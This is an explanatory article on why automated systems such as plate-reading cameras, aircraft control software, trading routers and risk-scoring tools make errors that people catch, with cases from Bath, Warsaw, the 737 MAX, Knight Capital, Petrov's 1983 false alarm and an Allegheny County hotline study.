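# Why automated systems miss simple errors that human operators catch

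## What counts as a common-sense failure in an automated system?

An automated system is a machine or program that senses or receives data, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Examples include autopilots, speed cameras, trading programs and driverless taxis. Most have an operator, the person who runs or supervises the system and can intervene. Occasionally, a system whose parts all work does something that an ordinary competent person in the same situation would see is wrong. This is a common-sense failure, and it results from the way people built or trained the system.

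### A sweater in a bus lane

In 2021 David and Paula Knight, a couple from Surrey, received a £60 penalty for driving in a bus lane in Bath. ITV News' *Couple fined for driving in Bath bus lane* (2021) dates the alleged offence to 29 July, when neither of them was in the city. The photograph sent with the notice showed a woman on foot. The BBC's *Bus lane camera mistakes woman's sweater for number plate* reports that the camera system had read the word "knitter" on her top as KN19 TER, the personalised plate on Mr Knight's van.

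The misreading is less strange than it sounds, because five of the seven characters are the same in both strings and a capital I looks much like a 1. The only other difference is a T read as a 9, and Mr Knight thought the woman's handbag had covered one of the letters. KN19 TER also follows the standard format of a modern British plate, as the technology site Hackaday pointed out, so a check on format alone would have accepted it.

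The fine had risen to £90 by the time the couple took the notice seriously, as Shah (2021) reported in *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman's top*. Mrs Knight rang the council, where a member of staff told her she would need to pay, then looked at the picture and burst out laughing. The council cancelled the fine.

Most automated systems follow the same steps as the Bath camera. The system receives a signal, in this case a picture of the lane. It reads the plate in the picture as KN19 TER and concludes that the vehicle with that plate is in the lane. It then applies the rule that a vehicle in the lane without permission during restricted hours has committed a contravention, and acts by sending a notice to the registered keeper. In Bath, the error occurred when the system interpreted the picture. The rule and the notice would have been correct if the van had really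 been there.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) divides automation in nearly the same way, into acquiring information, analysing it, recommending a decision and executing an action. Designers can automate more or less of this process. In the paper's simulated air traffic control task, one version of the software only highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same height, while the other ordered one aircraft of a conflicting pair to climb 1,000 feet.

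The Department for Transport's *Civil Enforcement of Road Traffic Contraventions* (2022) describes how unattended traffic cameras in England are meant to work. The device detects a possible contravention, records a wide view of the scene and a close-up of the plate, and sends both to a back office with the time and place. An enforcement officer there decides whether to issue a notice. Bath already had such a check under Bath & North East Somerset Council's *Bus Lane Enforcement Policy* (2016), which has an officer review the captures before any notice goes out. Mrs Knight concluded that nobody had looked at the picture. The council's statements to the BBC and ITV don't make clear whether an officer skipped the image or saw it and approved it.

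### Specification, proxy, brittleness, judgement

A specification is the written or implied statement of what a system must do and under which conditions. For a bus lane camera, the written part might be to record vehicles that have no permission to be in the lane. Most people would never think to mention that the characters the camera reads should be attached to a vehicle.

*Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* attributes the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car to two such gaps in the design. The car did not alert its safety driver when the vision software struggled to identify a potential threat, and it could not detect that the driver was distracted. The designers had not listed either function as an important requirement. More generally, the paper argues that engineers who overestimate a system's capabilities will write incomplete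 requirements, and that the omissions stay hidden until they cause a failure.

A proxy is a measurable signal that a system uses in place of the fact it is meant to establish. Plate-like characters in the lane were a proxy for a vehicle in the lane. Which?'s *The truth about car park cameras* describes another proxy. Cameras log when a car enters and leaves a car park, and the system treats the time between as time parked. If the cameras miss the first exit and the second entry, the system records two short visits as one long stay. A researcher at the magazine received two penalty notices within three months this way, after dropping his partner at a station.

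Proxies work until the situation shifts, and then performance may drop sharply. A system is brittle if this happens when a situation differs only slightly from those it was built or trained for. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, are known for this weakness and can struggle with data that looks even a little different from what they learned on. The difference is slight by human standards, in the way that a pedestrian in a bus lane looks ordinary to a person but is an unusual case for an automated plate reader.

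In such moments, people exercise situational judgement, deciding what a rule or goal requires here and now from whatever facts turn out to matter. Parking enforcement needs a lot of it. According to Jalopnik's *The Dutch Are Using AI To Ticket Cars*, camera cars in the Netherlands scan 250 to 375 million vehicles a year, leading to three to five million tickets, of which about 500,000 go to legally parked cars. Holders of disabled permits get a disproportionate share, because a permit can be properly displayed in the car and still not show in the photograph. An attendant on foot could walk round the car and look for the permit. An attendant would probably also ignore a driver who had pulled over to let a passenger out, and could ask a badly parked driver to move instead of writing a ticket.

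### A three-part test

Not every embarrassing output deserves the label. An action counts as a common-sense failure when all of the following hold:

- The information needed to avoid the mistake was available to the system or easy to get.
- The system ran as its makers built or trained it.
- An ordinary competent person in the same situation would have seen the error.

The sweater case counts as a common-sense failure. The picture showed a woman and no vehicle, nobody reported a malfunction, and the person on the telephone saw the mistake at a glance.

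The requirement about information excludes cases where the system lacked the information it needed. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate, and the school's gun-detection software gave no warning. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that he was too far from the cameras for the software to detect the weapon. A guard watching the same screens would presumably have missed it too. The requirement also excludes many of the wrong Dutch parking tickets if one goes by the photograph alone, since the officers who review the images see no more than the software does. The questionable decision in those cases was to judge parking from a passing car.

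A common-sense failure occurs when equipment is running as built, not when it is broken. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a literature review, calls whatever pushes a system into a bad state a fault, the bad state an error, and the resulting departure from correct behaviour a failure. A dead sensor or a drifting clock is a fault, and engineers know how to watch for it. The Department for Transport requires an unattended camera to suspend enforcement if its clock loses synchronisation, its reported position is off by more than 30 metres, its enforcement schedule or encryption keys are out of date, or local conditions such as temperature go beyond certified limits. None of these checks tests whether the picture contains a vehicle, so a system can pass all its self-checks and still issue a fine based on a picture of a pedestrian's clothing.

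Coding slips are harder to separate from common-sense failures, because a computer runs a slip exactly as written. They can be told apart by whether the program differs from what its makers meant to write. In September 2023, the software that processes traffic offences in Queensland applied double penalty points to offences that did not carry them. About 2,000 drivers got wrong notices and 626 lost their licences, according to *Camera AI giao thông mắc lỗi khó hiểu* on the Vietnamese news site CafeF. The cameras had identified the images correctly, and any programmer shown the faulty step would have called it a bug. The Bath software, by contrast, found plate-like text and reported a match, as it was designed to do. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) similarly distinguishes aviation automation that fails from automation that "performs as designed" and still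 leads to a safety event.

Deliberate attacks only sometimes exploit a common-sense failure. Which? describes a motorist who received nine parking notices between March and October 2025 because somebody had cloned his number plate. This case fails the test because the forgery would have fooled an attendant as well. Hackaday described a hypothetical protest in which people walk about in fake number plates to flood the system with false fines, which would not fool any attendant. The protesters would be exploiting the same weakness as in Bath, but deliberately, and defending against adversaries is a separate problem.

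Finally, some problems are hard for people too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, includes the case of Tim Hansen, a Dutch driver who was fined €380 for holding a phone at the wheel in October 2023, when by his account he was only scratching his head. Hansen suspects that the training photographs showed many people with a phone at the ear and few or none with an empty hand there, so the software learned to treat a hand near the ear as a sign of a phone. His explanation is plausible, but a human reviewer also looked at the photograph and confirmed the fine. CafeF reports a similar case in the Australian state of Victoria, where the software and the staff who checked its work both mistook a hand at a driver's ear for a phone, which cost him 661 Australian dollars. If reviewers make the same mistake with the same picture, the picture is ambiguous, and the machine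 has not missed anything obvious.

### The clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025 a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown because ZeroEyes weapon-detection software had flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. According to the police report quoted in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown* (2025), the boy was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day and held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". Those details make this a less clear example of a common-sense failure than the sweater.

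The software appears to have run as trained, so the case meets that part of the test. The information needed to catch the error was also available, if only just, since dispatchers who looked at the image more closely told the officer on the scene that the rifle might be a band instrument. It is less clear that an ordinary competent person would have caught the error. Trained ZeroEyes staff, hired for their military or police experience, review each alert before it goes out, and they let this one through. Someone in the corridor who knew about the dress-up day would have seen the mistake at once, but the reviewers had only a still image and a few seconds to decide.

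The parties also disagree about whether anything went wrong. "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of the company, told The Washington Post, and the district's superintendent said the system had worked as intended. The OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025), an incident-monitor entry, calls the event a malfunction, though its summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. If the specification is "report guns", the alert was a mistake. If it is "report anything that might be a gun", as Alaimo says his customers want, the alert was correct and the lockdown was a consequence of caution. The test depends on agreement about what would have been right, so it cannot settle this case, and the clarinet is best treated as borderline.

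### Rules, training and language

The systems in the rest of this account fall into three kinds, which go wrong in different ways.

Some automated systems follow hand-written rules. A programmer sets out in advance what the system should do under each condition. One of the simplest examples is a speed camera that compares a measured speed with a limit. Anyone who can read the program can trace why it acted as it did, but programs of this kind have still caused accidents in aircraft and in financial trading.

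Others learn from data. Developers collect examples, often thousands or millions, and a learning procedure adjusts the program until its answers match them, without anyone writing down what a seat belt looks like. *AI Traffic Cameras Become Central To Broader Road Safety Plans*, by the British law firm B P Collins, contrasts older cameras, which measure how a vehicle moves, with newer ones that assess what the driver is doing. In a six-month trial on the M4 motorway, the newer cameras detected over 25,000 drivers holding phones, which speed cameras cannot do. But the newer cameras also make a new kind of mistake, as in Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026).

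Language models also learn from data, in their case enormous amounts of text, and they respond in text to requests in ordinary words. Increasingly, they also act on requests by running programs or using other software. Unlike the other systems, they get their specification with each request, and people leave most of it out. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash does not add that the car has to get there.

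Many working systems are mixtures. A trained component may read the plate while a hand-written rule decides on the fine.

### Simple for whom?

An error is simple if a person could avoid it with little effort, however hard it is to engineer a system that avoids it. People can tell a woman from a van without effort, but doing so may never have been part of the camera's task. The camera routinely reads number plates all day, which most people could not do without losing concentration. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *The Camera That Mistook a Woman's Jumper for a Car* (2021) describes human surveillance decisions as "approximately right" and says that when the technology fails, "it's precisely wrong". The Bath system, for example, produced an exact registration, and the council sent a bill to the address linked to it.

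Errors also look simpler afterwards than they did at the time. People who know how an event turned out tend to judge it more predictable than they would have beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. It is among the better-supported findings about human judgement; *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on it. Professionals probably have this bias too. In *Investigators are human too*, a study of how people judge patient safety incidents, participants rated the incidents at about 4 out of 5 for avoidability however bad the outcome was. The study suggests hindsight as a possible reason, though it did not ask participants how they had reached their ratings.

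This matters for nearly every case above, because the reader learns the answer before seeing the picture. Even the council employee's laugh is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mrs Knight had just told the employee that something was wrong. The judgments of people who saw the image without being told are better evidence, and in the Dutch phone case and the Florida clarinet case those people agreed with the machine. The objection applies less to the sweater case than to most, since a photograph with no vehicle in it is odd evidence of driving even to someone who doesn't know the outcome. But it is also the kind of story that newspapers pick up. Which? cites an estimate that British plate cameras are about 97% accurate, which still means more than two million misreads a day, and hardly any of those will have been funny.

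## How does a control program that works as written do something absurd?

Official investigators have traced a few failures of hand-written programs in enough detail to compare the rule each program followed, the values it received and what people nearby could see.

### Nine seconds in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. One of the two pilots and one passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the aircraft as serviceable, though three of its main tyres were badly worn.

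An airliner has several ways to slow down after landing. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers and reversers can bring an aircraft down if they open fully in flight, so the A320's computers kept them locked until sensors indicated a landing. The conditions were:

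- Ground spoilers extend if the crew has selected them and either the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs have compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 72 knots.
- Thrust reversers deploy if the crew has selected them and the shock absorbers on both main legs have compressed.
- Wheel brakes, in their normal mode, work once the wheels on both main legs exceed 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

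Every condition requires both landing gear legs. Two aircraft that landed earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. A tailwind of about 18 knots increased their ground speed, and the pilot banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. The right leg therefore touched down first, while the wings were still carrying much of the plane's weight.

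| Seconds after first touch | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main leg compresses |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main leg compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers reach full extension |
| 12 | 1,756 m | 144 knots | Reversers begin to move |
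| About 13 | 1,830 m | 136 knots | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Runway ends |

For nine seconds the left leg carried too little weight to compress. The alternative test for the spoilers, wheel speed, did not help either, because wheels that barely touch a wet runway are slow to spin up. The commission thought the tyres were probably aquaplaning, or riding on a film of water, from the start. The aircraft hit an embankment ninety metres past the runway and caught fire.

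The sensors were accurate, because the left leg had not compressed. But the program used compression as a proxy for having landed, and within three seconds the aircraft's nose wheel and right main wheels were on the runway. Its radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read zero for nearly the whole nine seconds. The pilots could tell that they were down. The one flying pressed the brakes right after the first touch and asked his colleague for help when nothing happened. They wrongly thought that both main legs were firmly on the runway, but they were right that the aircraft needed to stop. The cockpit had no control to override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

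Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that much of the internet discussion of aircraft accidents was qualitative, which makes it impossible to judge how much a computer's behaviour mattered. The official figures allow a rough estimate for this landing. The aircraft travelled 755 metres during the nine-second delay, and the commission estimated that it needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. If the spoilers and reversers had opened at the first touch, it would probably have stopped in time, with little to spare.

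The commission still listed the crew's decisions first among the causes. The cockpit display showed a tailwind well over the aircraft's 10-knot limit, the crew had switched off the weather radar, and they could still have abandoned the landing. The pilots recognised at once that they had landed, but they had failed to act on the wind throughout the approach.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX acted when it should not have because of a false reading, whereas at Warsaw a correct reading led a program to withhold an action. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation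 System), which tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

Both KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, and the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigator, set out the original rule. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down when all of these held:

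- The autopilot was off.
- The flaps were fully retracted.
- The angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed relative to sound.

The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS ran on one flight control computer at a time and used only that computer's sensor. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. According to KNKT, the designers assumed pilots would use the switches to fully rebalance the aircraft each time.

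On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing also disabled this cutout whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back is a pilot's most natural response to a falling nose, but it would no longer stop the stabilizer while MCAS was active.

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar fitted a replacement sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor was miscalibrated and read about 21 degrees higher than the one on the right. The common-sense failure was in the software's response to this fault. At one point on the accident flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right read minus 3, and the program acted on the left reading without confirming it.

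The aircraft could already compare the readings. Boeing's requirements called for an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. However, the supplier's software activated the message only for the roughly 20% of airlines that had chosen an optional display, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the discrepancy in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

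### The evening before

The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening as Lion Air flight 043. The captain knew about the new sensor and mentioned it in his briefing. Just after take-off his stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for 96 minutes, until landing. He compared the displays, found his own were wrong and handed control to the first officer, whose instruments were correct.

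Then the nose began to drop. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain concluded that the stabilizer was running away. He used the cutout switches to disconnect its motor, and the movements stopped. When he reconnected it a few minutes later, they returned almost immediately. He disconnected it again, and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

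Bloomberg's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Boeing 737 MAX 8* credits the pilot in the spare seat with the diagnosis, citing unnamed sources, while KNKT attributes it to the captain. Either way, the pilots needed only to notice that the stabilizer was moving when it should not have been, and to have a switch that stopped it. They did not need to know what MCAS was or which sensor it used.

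Very little of this reached the next crew. In the maintenance log, the captain recorded disagreements in speed and altitude and a warning light. He left out the runaway stabilizer, the cutout switches and the stick shaker, which he thought the other problems had caused. The switches were back in their normal position after landing, so the engineer could not tell they had been used. The engineer flushed the lines that measure air pressure, ran a test and released the aircraft. Even the full troubleshooting procedure for the logged alerts would not have found the fault, because it did not include checking the angle sensor's value. The captain also filed a safety report that described a trim system "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

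Flight 610 left Jakarta early on 29 October. *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, a summary of the accident, notes that the crew's briefing did not mention the previous night's log entry. The stick shaker started again, and the pilots' instruments showed different readings. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which took the first officer more than a minute to find.

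MCAS first acted when the flaps were fully retracted. The crew extended them again, which happened to switch MCAS off because it ran only with the flaps retracted. About two minutes later they retracted the flaps, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS resumed the same second the flaps reached zero. Over the next six minutes it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept raising the nose with his switches, so he had clearly noticed the movement, but KNKT's timeline records no exchange between the pilots about it.

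He then asked the first officer to take over. After an eight-second nose-down movement, the first officer corrected for one second. After a later movement of the same length, he corrected for two seconds. His pull on the control column reached 93 pounds. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the handover, and all 189 people on board died.

Boeing had relied on pilots to contain a failure of this sort. To assess the risk, it moved the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. The NTSB found that Boeing did not simulate a false sensor reading, so those pilots faced no stick shaker or conflicting instrument readings. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing also assumed that crews would readily recognise unintended movements and counter them within three seconds. In 2016 Boeing increased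 how far MCAS could move the stabilizer at low speeds to 2.5 degrees, from a maximum of 0.6 in the original design, but left the hazard rating unchanged.

The investigators blamed more than the software. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Associated Press, 2019) describes a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that KNKT listed nine contributing factors.

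In March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS acted on the reading, even though an airliner climbing normally could not be at anything like that angle. That crew did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already out of balance and they struggled to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that the switches were on again later, and after another automatic movement the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

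### An order with no end

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. It had its most expensive 45 minutes without any sensors being involved. Its order router, SMARS, received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges to fill them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, explains how an obsolete part of the router came back into use.

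That part, known as Power Peg, sent child orders, counted the shares traded, and stopped when the count reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's software and did not retest Power Peg. The old code could still send child orders, but it no longer stopped when the parent order was filled.

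In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of shares. It lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million for every minute the problem lasted.

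From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The name of a function that had been out of use for nine years probably meant little to many of them anyway. No one acted on the emails before the market opened at 9:30, or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

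Staff saw the effects but did not find the cause. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show the limit, and the account held trades from several sources. While the router kept trading, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too. The firm later paid $12 million to settle charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

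Knight is a less clear case than the aircraft. Its programmers never meant Power Peg to run in 2012, so the trigger was an ordinary mistake in installing software, much like the faulty penalty points in Queensland. The common-sense failure came afterwards, when the router kept filling orders that were already full and had no way to detect that this was pointless.

### The signal and the fact behind it

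The A320's designers wanted the spoilers and reversers to unlock once the aircraft had landed, but the program checked the shock absorbers and wheels. Boeing wanted MCAS to respond to a high angle of attack, but the program checked the reading from a single sensor. Power Peg was supposed to stop when a customer's order was filled. It had once checked a running count of shares, but after 2005 it had no working check.

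Proxies like these can work for years. The Warsaw aircraft had made more than 6,700 flights, and the lock presumably opened on time in nearly all of them. A proxy fails when the signal stops matching the fact it stands for. After landing, an aircraft's weight normally presses down on both legs, but at Warsaw the speed and bank delayed that. On the Lion Air aircraft, a bad part meant that the sensor's reading no longer matched the airflow. None of the programs could detect the mismatch because they had no instructions to check the signal against the fact.

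The programs also contained nothing about the purpose of their actions. MCAS existed to stop the nose from rising too far. On flight 610, it began its last nose-down movement two seconds after another system on the aircraft had sounded a terrain warning, when the aircraft was already falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. Another part of Knight's software had detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router. A clerk told to buy 500 shares for a customer would stop long before the 19,000th purchase, even without being told to count, because the clerk would know the customer wanted only 500.

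### Were these just design errors?

An engineer could argue that these accidents need no special explanation, because the rules were badly specified and better ones would have prevented them. This is largely true of each accident on its own, but some fixes would have solved more of the problem than others.

The A320's designers could have let the spoilers open when only one leg had compressed, or under a lighter load. That would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also have made the spoilers more likely to open during a bounce, or when a pilot touches one wheel down and decides to climb away again. The looser rule would still be a proxy for being on the ground, and it would fail on other landings. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw recommended that Airbus study a way for crews to use the spoilers and thrust reversers in an emergency, whatever the sensors indicated. This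 would have let the pilots decide, since they could see the runway, though at Warsaw they were mistaken about the left leg. No change to the lock would have dealt with the tailwind or the excess speed.

MCAS had a more obvious fix. If the software had compared the two sensors and turned off when they disagreed, it would very likely have stayed inactive on both fatal flights. Such a check can't determine which sensor is right, or detect an error when both are wrong in the same way. It also wouldn't have changed Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The NTSB made its recommendations for that reason. Boeing had already developed a software update, but manufacturers were still using the same assessment process for other designs.

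Knight's failure would have been the easiest to prevent. The SEC pointed out that a second person checking the installation could have caught the missed server, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken count. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That control would have been especially useful because it tests whether the program is achieving its purpose, regardless of what has gone wrong inside. Knight could have built it easily, since the purpose was to trade a certain number of shares and that number was already in its computers. An aircraft's computers have no comparable number that shows whether the plane has landed. They can only infer this from sensors, so improving their specification means finding better proxies for landing.

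Hindsight also affects judgements of designers. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable in which managers and designers, blamed for an accident, protest that they could not have known the consequences. That defence is stronger for Warsaw, where several unusual conditions coincided, than for MCAS, where the aircraft already had a second sensor and Boeing had specified a message to compare the two.

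People tend to add missing conditions to a specification only after an accident reveals them, and no list of conditions can cover every exception. Knight limited the prices of its orders, for example, but the limit did not apply to orders received before the market opened, such as the 212 that caused the loss. In October 2011 another of its trading systems had used leftover test data to quote prices on a live market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line about test data to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for some other reason, as the router did the following August.

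## Do human operators catch these errors?

Designers often rely on a person to notice when a machine's output makes no sense. Bath's policy had an officer review the bus lane pictures, and Boeing counted on pilots to stop a runaway stabilizer. Some operators have done this job very well, in one famous case with only minutes to do it.

### Five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Tensions with Washington were high after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov's task was to report what he saw to commanders who would have had very little time to decide whether to strike back, and he told his superiors that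 it was a false alarm.

In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. The warning satellites watched for the glare of rocket engines as a sign of a launch, and that night sunlight reflecting off high clouds produced a similar signal.

Petrov did not know about the clouds, and in interviews years later he gave other reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and starting a nuclear war with five made no sense to him. As an engineer, he also knew the system was new, and he suspected that the authorities had rushed it into service. Ground radar showed nothing, although missiles launched from America would not yet have risen above its horizon when he made his first report. He relied on knowledge that the software did not contain, about how people start wars and about the system's own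 history.

Petrov's reasoning could have been wrong. Five missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership would have looked the same on his screen, and he later put the odds of a real attack at about even. He also thought that some of his colleagues, career soldiers trained to follow procedure, might have reported an attack, so it is hard to say whether an ordinary competent officer would have caught the error.

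### A cargo that was not there

A more recent near miss began when an operator missed the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that a report circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

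An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, other public information and classified signals intelligence. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the report was formatted like any other and commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was getting ready when officials rechecked the intelligence and called off the operation.

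The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the error by going back to the underlying information. It is unclear why they checked it. They probably had an advantage over the commanders because they could see the evidence, whereas a finished report shows only the conclusion. The first analyst also had the evidence, but seems to have accepted the chatbot's interpretation of it.

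The case may not be a common-sense failure. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Anyone could have seen the mistake if the manifest listed tractor parts, but it would have taken an expert to spot it if the manifest listed industrial equipment that a weapons programme might also use.

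### The catches that nobody hears about

Stories like these are a poor guide to how often operators succeed. Petrov became famous because he was right and a machine was wrong when the stakes were enormous. Few people hear about it when a cockpit warning stops a tired crew from flying into a hill, so the public record contains many more cases of people correcting machines than the reverse.

The record also leaves out many of the operators' successes. When an enforcement officer deletes a picture of a pedestrian, there is no fine and no news story. Few people would know about the Lion Air crew who switched off the stabilizer motor if the same aircraft had not crashed the next morning. Accident reports are biased in the opposite direction from hero stories, because investigators mostly study cases where nobody caught the problem. Measuring how well operators perform requires counting all cases,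 including routine ones.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such a count possible. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether an allegation of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will be placed outside the home and the risk that someone will call about the child again. The tool shows the worker the highest score for any child in the case. If the placement score is 18 or more, it labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wants to drop the case needs a supervisor's approval.

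For some time after the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. Many scores were still correct or close, but some were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. The data covered 11,802 cases, excluding those in which the worker had no choice.

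| Cases | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Displayed as mandatory, all cases | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The workers investigated underrated cases about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores. If they had followed only the number, the first two rows would be the same. They investigated the cases that should have been mandatory about as often when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right. The visits that followed suggest that they chose well. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underrated families in the 11-to-15 group, compared with 15% of the other families in that group whom they visited.

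The workers did less well with scores that were too high. They noticeably discounted these scores only in the top range, and even there, most cases mistakenly labeled mandatory were still investigated. Some of those cases may have deserved an investigation anyway.

The workers could disagree with a wrong score without suspecting a fault in the tool. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct, and a judgment based on those sources will often differ from a wrong score. They were not ignoring the tool, because after its launch their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than before. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and ask whether later recruits would do as well. The study was retrospective, so it could not separate the effect of that experience from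 the effect of access to the records.

A score of 12 that should have been 17 is also a less obvious error than a fine for a sweater. The study is evidence that operators with their own information can correct a machine's ordinary errors, which is arguably harder than catching absurd ones.

### The broken leg

Psychologists had been arguing about such corrections for decades. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible who learned that the professor had just broken his leg would disregard the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it, even though a broken leg would almost certainly keep him at home.

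This is the best case for an override, an operator's decision to set aside what an automated system recommends or does. But people rarely have such good reasons. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep a man at home. A feeling that the professor looked tired this morning can seem just as decisive to the person making the prediction, though it is harder to verify and much less likely to keep him at home.

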